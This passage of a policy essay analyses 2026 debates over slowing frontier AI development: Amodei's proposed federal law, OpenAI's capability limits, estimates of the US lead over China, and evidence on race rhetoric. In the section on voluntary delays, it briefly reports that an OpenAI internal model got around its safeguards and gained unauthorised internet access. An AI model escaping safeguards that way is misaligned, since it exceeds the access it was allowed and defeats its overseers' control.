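The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to Amodei, it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. The administration was therefore willing to support more outside scrutiny of the companies only about two weeks after Trump had opposed slowing them down. These positions are compatible because evaluators need not slow a company down much. The Accord went further than the companies' voluntary offers by covering the whole industry, but it only advocated these steps, which is much weaker than requiring them by law.

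### Amodei's proposals in November

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, in which he outlined a federal law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to submit to testing and audits
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance
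- a further set of rules would pace the frontier as a whole.

The first three would show whether a company was being careful. The fourth and fifth would directly restrict how fast it could develop AI. No law he had proposed in 2023 or in June 2026 would have done that, although he had accepted in 2023 that safety standards might slow development as a side effect.

Amodei wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He also thought that people should still be able to sue a company that complied with the law but failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI had asked the White House for nearly the opposite in March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both saw China as a rival, but Amodei did not think the rivalry justified a lighter law.

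According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered people who objected that China would not slow down by arguing that America had other ways to hold China back, had to balance the fear of China against the need for safety, and had a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. To hold China back, he supported three bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. In June he had described the first two as good first steps towards tighter export controls.

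In the third part of this answer, Amodei turned the September limit into a reassurance. He had emphasised in September that America must not slow down by more than its lead, and in November he emphasised that the lead left room for what he wanted to do. The two statements are consistent, but he did not define "reasonable", and his argument depends on how accurate the estimate of the lead is. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. He thought America had about nine times as much as China.

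Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, agreed with Amodei about state laws, liability and China, but called Anthropic's safety standards "still woefully inadequate". He said Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top on safety, and that this drew other companies into both races. If Anthropic's standards are too low, the companies develop AI faster without making it safe enough. Amodei had conceded that a company could have some influence from second place, which weakens the safety argument for staying in front.

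### What the companies did voluntarily

Anthropic's delay in training its next model was to last until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the company's 14-day wait before using new frontier models in its research a small first step towards a speed limit. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. These delays partly answer Sacks, since neither company waited for a law. But they lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies chose the length and conditions.

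Anthropic also began publishing more about its own speed. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

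The first results showed how competition can limit this scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

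That reason may well be sound, because publishing a faster way to train models could make the race worse. Anthropic also let METR disclose that material had been removed and say which conclusions depended on it. But with that material hidden, the public has to trust METR's judgement on the question that now matters most to Amodei's case for slowing down. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

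### OpenAI's reply and the problem of measuring pace

Altman and Brockman replied to Amodei's second essay the day it appeared. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two principles they proposed were "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described this as a proposal for an agreement between AI companies.

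OpenAI's leaders made a similar suggestion in May 2023, that the main developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. The new proposal returns to that idea after two years in which the company mostly asked for lighter rules. But OpenAI still takes national rivalry into account. Altman and Brockman wrote that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems.

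Downes (2026) wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the essay was "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since a company could raise an evolving limit whenever it wanted to pass it. Whether OpenAI's limits would restrain a company depends on what the company must show before raising one and on how capability is measured.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a measure earlier in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 for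 the first model and 2 for the second. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This condition depends on what researchers can do to keep AI under control, whereas the one Amodei set in September depends on how far behind China is. A company that kept such a promise would have to wait for the safety research even if its lead ran out, unless the promise included an exception for rivals.

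Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and in return published the company's loss figures, data that companies rarely share. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which companies teach models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

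Limits on computing power have a similar weakness.

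## How large is the US lead, and is China running the same race?

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Anyone applying his rule has to know how long that lead is and whether China would use a slowdown to overtake the US.

### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

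Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in November in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, put the lead at six to nine months. Brookings put it at "several months or more". An online discussion of a May evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, was titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*.

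Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) called this near parity.

Both findings can be true, because if American and Chinese models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will almost match even if the American models reached that level months earlier. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. One participant in the online discussion thought the government's evaluation showed DeepSeek doing well on public tests but worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on unseen ones. The participant added that a less charitable reader would notice that only the US government could run the unseen tests.

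Estimates of a lead can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Its long-run figures show the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. Progress at the frontier may have sped up, which could explain the difference and would mean that each month of lead represented a larger gap in capability than before.

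Release dates can also mislead about the size of the lead. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but a US export-control order suspended access to it until 1 July. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third on a leading index, behind two American systems. In *China has subverted the AI race*, Cain (2026) saw the American lead as fragile. But the five weeks between the two launches don't show how long Moonshot would need to match the leader.

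American companies also hold some models back, as OpenAI did with Astra 6.1, so comparing released models may understate their lead. If they delay more releases for safety reasons, the gap between released models will shrink even if the actual lead does not.

### Computing power, chips and copying

The gap in computing power is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Wang's figure is seven to one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives roughly ten to one, after weighting each country's stock of AI processors by effectiveness.

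China can be far behind in computing power and only months behind in models because companies use just a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, as RAND points out. The shortage limits how widely Chinese companies can deploy AI and how many approaches they can try more than it limits their training of frontier models. They have also learned to use computing power more efficiently. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 about models that save computing power by activating only some of their parameters for each token. He also described new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that handle long texts with less computation.

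National totals can also mislead, because one well-equipped company may be enough to reach the frontier. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China had enough chips to match leading American training runs of about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. But if current trends continue, training a single frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030.

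Chip controls matter because China still makes few advanced chips. Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1–2% of the roughly 6.9 million for the United States. This gap is wider than the ten-to-one ratio in the other estimates because it covers one year's production, while they count all the chips each country has, including China's foreign ones. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI note that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia.

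The gap would narrow if China could buy more of those chips. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 under certain conditions. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use it, according to AI Frontiers. China also gets smuggled chips that nobody can count reliably, so the American advantage may be smaller than estimated. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expected Chinese companies to catch up if Washington left loopholes in its export controls and did nothing about distillation.

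Chinese copying makes the US lead less secure, which weakens the case for slowing down, but it also strengthens that case by making China's progress depend on America's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### Can America afford to slow down?

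In October 2026 Parrack examined this question in a paper for Forethought, a research organisation. The paper assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers its effect on national security. Pacing here means that companies run frontier research below full speed, for example under a cap on the computing power they use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

Parrack argues that America's real advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power, at about nine to one, rather than a research lead of a few months. More computing power allows more experiments at once and, as AI improves, more AI researchers. Research does not speed up in proportion, however. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. (The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.)

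If so, the American company could slow to roughly half speed and still keep up. Alternatively, the United States could use twice as much computing power for research as China and devote the rest to safety and security. By the same square-root rule, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast as China.

Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the computing lead would also let America run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The ratio could be higher once research is subtracted. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. America then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack's figure of 17 assumes that America matches China's research only once. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14 to one.

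Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow companies much, if at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models. Without that protection, China could copy the models and close much of the American lead overnight. The point about setbacks is plausible, but it is a guess about what a slower OpenAI would have avoided.

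One of the three objections the paper considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. If five American companies shared nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units, still more than a Chinese project that used the country's entire one unit. By the square-root rule, each American company's research would be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project's.

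A more serious objection is that export controls might fail while America slows down. If the ratio fell to three to one, each of the five companies would have only 0.6 units, less than the pooled Chinese project would have. Parrack's case for pacing therefore depends heavily on keeping the controls effective.

The remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of the lead range from near parity to nine months, so companies could easily misjudge how much of it was left. America's ability to deploy more AI would limit the harm, unless a small advantage in capability proved decisive.

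Parrack concludes that the US lead looks large enough to allow pacing. The record since 2023 gives some reason to doubt this, because a large advantage in research speed should widen the gap, but the gap has shrunk in Stanford's scores. Copying may explain the shrinkage. The advantage in computing power may also matter more once AI does most of the research.

### A gift to China?

Leavy, who called the slowdown plan a gift to China, sees two ways to win the race: making the open model that everyone else builds on, and reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, since nobody can recall an open model or control who changes it. He adds that China already leads in open models, and that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

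The Qwen figures are weak evidence for his conclusion. China gained its lead in open models while American companies were working at full speed, mostly on closed models. A slowdown that banned open models would widen that lead, but Parrack's version would limit research and leave companies free to deploy AI.

In his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) cites Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. America could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles, but a better AI system helps its owner build the next one, so the leader keeps pulling away.

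This is a good reason to keep some of the lead in reserve in case the estimates are wrong, but not to reject every slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China and that its lead is growing. A safety rule that slightly slowed progress on models would leave the advantage in computing power intact.

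### What China says it wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China is not running the race Americans describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the paper at length. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he writes, but almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the US-China race story is in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies that are mainly American. Many prominent promoters of the US-China story stand to gain investment or lighter regulation from it.

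He does not deny that the two countries compete. With Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, he wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that its leaders had not made it a national priority. He and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. They wrote that Beijing's main aim was to spread AI through the economy, so that growth would depend less on cheap exports.

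China's published plans largely support this. Its AI+ Initiative, the main national blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would require.

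Researchers in China disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believe true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If Chinese leaders accept this view, they have less reason to put all their resources into the systems that American companies are racing to build.

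Chinese officials have also shown interest in AI safety. A 2024 Communist Party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security, and in February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. At a conference in Shanghai that year, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for AI to be safe and controllable. These are mostly promises and new organisations, so they are little evidence of how carefully Chinese companies test their models.

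The leaders of Chinese AI companies sound more like their American counterparts. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to pursue AGI. Their companies have much less money to spend on it. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while four large American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year.

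Other evidence counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. According to Brookings, China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. China also announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* largely agrees with him but limits its judgement to what China says and does in public. It also cites an October 2025 NBC report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Much of the evidence for his view comes from him and his co-authors, including the writer of the Transformer article, and some of it predates the rapid progress of 2026.

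American companies have overstated the threat before. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars to compete with it. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the Chinese state has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. The evidence is weaker on whether Chinese companies would get there anyway. A company that stays seven months behind the Americans, partly by copying them, will follow them to superintelligence whatever Beijing plans. But a follower that depends on copying is less likely to overtake, so a rival is less likely to win if American developers wait. By the earlier formula, that lowers the risk those developers can justify. China's plans could also change, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns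 that talk of a race could cause one.

### How Chinese state media read the call to slow down

The state-run newspaper Global Times treated the September call as an attempt to protect American dominance. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns but argued that the companies were not acting on them. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. The company had also signed several computing deals, including an agreement to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

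Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the leading AI developers wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University expected costly tests and audits to slow smaller competitors more than the leading developers. In support, the newspaper quoted David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who also accused the leading developers of regulatory capture.

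The newspaper objected most strongly to Amodei's wish to keep chips from China while asking it to accept similar limits on its pace. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Neither he nor the newspaper said China would speed up if America slowed down, but their reaction suggests that Beijing would reject a slowdown designed to preserve America's lead. Leavy had the slowdown in mind when he called the plan a gift to China. Chinese analysts saw the plan as a way to hold China back, mainly because of the chip controls and barriers that would come with the slowdown.

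### How long a delay would the evidence permit?

The table applies the earlier calculation to each estimate of the lead. It assumes that America can slow down until China catches up and that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same rate.

| Basis for the estimate | Lead, and longest total delay | Time at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's scores, read as parity | almost none | almost none |
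| Smallest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 16 months |
| Average gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 28 months |
| Wang's estimate, November 2026 (Freedom Frequency) | 6–9 months | 24–36 months |
| Largest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 14 months | 56 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and only the largest gap would cover even one year. If the US wanted to keep three months of its lead in reserve, the average gap would allow a delay of only four months.

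Parrack's estimate would permit a much longer delay. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as China's, American companies could slow to China's speed without losing any of their lead. After a little over two years, they would have gained a year for safety work, and they could continue for as long as the advantage in computing power lasted. The delay could also be longer than the table suggests if slower American progress left China with less to copy, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

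## Did the race argument cause the change, or do other explanations fit better?

In 2025 the leading companies talked more about China than they had in 2023, and they asked for weaker rules. Rivalry with China may have caused the change, but other developments in those two years could also explain it. American companies were competing harder with each other, a new administration wanted to hear about dominance, and developers needed far more money from investors. Risk also proved hard to measure, and some leaders may have changed their minds.

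The table lists what one would expect to see if each of these were the main cause.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | promises weaken after Chinese advances, at every company that faces the same rival, and caution returns only if China falls back |
| Competition among US companies | exceptions in safety rules cover any rival, and companies loosen their rules when an American competitor is close or careless |
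| An administration keen on dominance | companies change what they tell officials after January 2025 but tell other audiences much the same as before |
| Investors and share sales | companies play down danger and avoid costly delays when they need money |
| Difficulty in measuring risk | judgement replaces precise thresholds, whether or not a rival is close |
| Sincere changes of mind | leaders tell every audience the same thing, point to new evidence and accept some cost |

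Several causes could also work together. A company might loosen its rules because it fears an American competitor, then cite China to defend the decision because officials respond to that argument.

### Before and after DeepSeek

American companies used the race argument long before DeepSeek released R1. In 2018, according to Transformer, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between countries and linked unrestricted AI development to the protection of American values. Several senators then took up the idea. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed SB 1047 and warned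 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The race argument was already available to the industry in 2023, when OpenAI asked for licences and Anthropic for compulsory tests, so it alone can't explain why they stopped asking. Fear of China may have grown since then, and DeepSeek's R1 was a good reason for that. But some of the loosening came before R1. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Anthropic broadened its competitor clause that October, three weeks before the US presidential election. Google DeepMind published its clause 15 days after R1 appeared, which is probably too soon for the clause to have been a response.

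The timing of OpenAI's later changes fits R1's release better. The company asked the White House for a voluntary scheme in March 2025 and added its competitor clause in April, and Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in May. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show that it had already given up on federal licences, because SB 1047 was a state bill. But R1 came out on the day Trump took office, so the dates can't show whether OpenAI was reacting to a stronger rival or to a new government.

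### What leaders told different audiences

Anthropic wrote almost nothing about keeping AI under control in its March 2025 advice to the White House, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, returned to the problem in public in April and June. The intended audience therefore explains the omission better than the race with China does.

Altman also named different rivals to different audiences. In a 2015 email to Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later he was warning US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". The 2015 email shows that Altman was already arguing that someone else would build AI anyway, with an American company as the rival, before China announced its AI ambitions. A single email from that time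 can't show what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2025.

Officials were also eager to hear about China before Trump returned. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios' account of private conversations with President Biden's senior team, who calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from winning. So the US government was worried about China both in 2023, when OpenAI proposed licences, and in 2025, when it proposed a voluntary scheme. The two administrations differed more clearly in their attitude to safety rules, which is evidence that the change of administration led OpenAI to weaken its request.

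The change of administration explains the safety frameworks less well, because companies write them for employees, customers and the public as well as for officials. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause while Biden was still president.

The race argument clearly affected at least one government decision, delaying and trimming an American executive order on AI. In 2026 Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he released a slightly slimmed-down version, with a 30-day period instead of a 90-day one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie added that China had had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years. But the decision was the president's, so it is weak evidence of how much risk any developer would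 accept.

### One rival and several responses

If the race with China were the main cause, companies that face it should have moved in roughly the same direction, but Nvidia and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about SB 53. Outside the industry, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that America needs federal safety standards to win, because people must trust AI before they will use it.

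Commercial interest could explain these differences, but so could sincere disagreement about AI. Transformer notes that several of Trump's officials and advisers doubt that AGI is near. People who share that doubt will think America wins by selling its technology as widely as possible, while people who expect AGI within a few years will want to keep chips away from China.

Competition among American companies explains the safety frameworks better than competition with China does. An American company could trigger any of the competitor clauses now in force, and the leading American companies are usually closer to each other than to any Chinese one. A leading company that delayed a model by three months could easily lose its place to another American company while staying ahead of every Chinese one.

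Microsoft and Google were already competing fiercely over AI in early 2023, when companies were asking for strict rules. Domestic competition can therefore explain why the rules loosened later only if it intensified. It probably did, as OpenAI's early advantage shrank.

### Measurement and money

Anthropic gave the difficulty of measuring risk as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in 2026. This is a good reason to replace precise thresholds with judgement, but not to loosen the rules, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well wait. Anthropic's reason for going ahead was that its competitors would not wait.

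The effect of money is harder to judge. When Altman warned about China in 2017, he also asked for government money. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer. He makes money if America builds as fast as he advised, but he may have chosen those investments because he believed his argument.

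However, Anthropic delayed training its next model while preparing to sell shares, and disclosed in its filing for the sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have done neither, unless it expected investors to pay more for a reputation for safety.

### Why September 2026 is the best test

The companies' leaders called for more caution in September 2026, even though China had not slowed down, Trump opposed a slowdown, and Anthropic was about to go public. If fear of China, pressure from the White House or the wishes of investors had determined how much caution the leaders expressed, they would have stayed quiet that month.

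The evidence of danger had changed, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face. This fits a sincere change of mind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays that put them at some disadvantage.

Public opinion may also have contributed to the change. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on messages about AI. In the first, the researchers told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, the researchers replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and this account had a sizable persuasive effect. The warnings had failed to persuade many people, but by August the leaders could point to an incident. They may have spoken up partly because more people were ready to listen.

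Amodei still took China into account, since he proposed slowing down only as far as America's lead would allow. Fear of China therefore seems to affect how far he would slow down more than whether he thinks slowing down is a good idea.

Competition between American companies best explains the exceptions in their safety frameworks, and the change of government best explains what they requested and left out in 2025. The race with China gave them a persuasive argument for those requests. It may have mattered more in private meetings, but outsiders have seen very little of what company leaders said in them after 2023.

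### Research on race language

Researchers were worried about race language well before the current dispute. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. They thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation. But they accepted that the race language partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its goals.

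CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how mass media frame AI, raised the similar concern that great powers might neglect safety if they perceive an arms race. Both papers describe a plausible mechanism, but neither shows that it led a particular company to take more risk.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines companies' submissions for the AI Action Plan and finds that the industry had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for example, wrote that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve America's security. The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Senators did resist that argument, however, when they rejected the ban on state AI laws.

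Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that traces the race argument from 2017 through export controls, military contracts and campaigns against regulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, though the article criticises Amodei as well as Altman. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases of groups exaggerating foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain.

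These studies show that companies often used the race to argue for things they wanted, but can't show what the companies would have requested without it. OpenAI, which had already opposed SB 1047, might have asked for protection from state laws anyway.

### Experiments on what the race argument does to people

An experiment can isolate the effect of an argument by showing it to some people and not to others. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) did this with 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that America should invest much more to stay ahead, along with a quotation from a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project". The other two groups read that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents. One of them also read Musk's warning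 about a third world war, and the other read the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could bring humanity dangers as well as benefits.

The researchers then asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages.

| What people read after the introduction | Agreed with more military investment | Disagreed with it | Agreed with cooperation |
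|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| America must stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The argument for staying ahead made almost no difference to support for military investment, which was if anything slightly lower among people who read it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the message with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure seems to refer to average scores on a five-point scale, since the share of people who agreed was only three percentage points lower than in the first group.

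However, every group had already read about an arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a nationalist argument, not the effect of mentioning the race. Also, the questions were about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) surveyed 2,000 registered voters online and asked more directly about speed and limits. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit AI development and 19% wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible. The pollsters then told them that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. 43% chose China's leadership and 36% chose rapid American development. The pollsters next asked whether they trusted China to keep an agreement, and then repeated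 the first question. Support for limits had fallen to 50%, and support for going as fast as possible had risen to 33%. Republicans moved towards speed by 16 points and Democrats by 12.

This is the largest effect in any of these studies, but also one of the least reliable. The poll had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answer for another reason, such as guessing what the pollsters wanted. Respondents also heard only one side of the argument. Even after hearing it, more of them supported limits than speed.

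*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition with China or the wrongful arrest of a man misidentified by facial recognition. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received only basic information about the organisation behind the email. Economic and geopolitical messages did no better than social and ethical ones. But the researchers measured engagement by clicks and webinar registrations, which show interest rather than support for any policy.

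Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot experiment with 199 Americans, who were less willing to encourage the use of advanced technology if a competing country owned it. The experiment measured attitudes toward a rival's technology, so it does not show that rivalry makes people accept more danger from their own country's technology.

Ordinary polls conflict on whether people prefer safety or leadership in AI. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over racing to be first. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. But in a survey by Public First, 43% prioritized staying at the frontier, and 35% preferred responsible development even if China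 took the lead. Differences in wording probably explain some of the conflict, and an advocacy group commissioned the poll that TIME reported.

Many people want both AI safety and American leadership in AI, but a survey question that makes them choose between the two can hide this. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at least six out of ten. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% of voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, while 8% chose no regulation.

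None of these experiments tested AI developers, and the public's responses might not predict theirs. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found a particularly large gap between the researchers and the public over how important it was to prevent risks from US-China competition. Company leaders also have inside information, and their money and careers are at stake. A useful experiment would give developers' safety staff identical test results for a model, describe its closest rival as Chinese to some and American to others, and ask whether they would release the model.

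### Do the race and the slowdown both serve the companies?

The cynical explanation is that the companies support whatever helps them at the time. The race argument helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. Meta funded the American Edge Project, whose adverts in 2025 warned of a race with China. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million, and one of its stated aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

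Karpf gives a similar account of the slowdown. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of everyone. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

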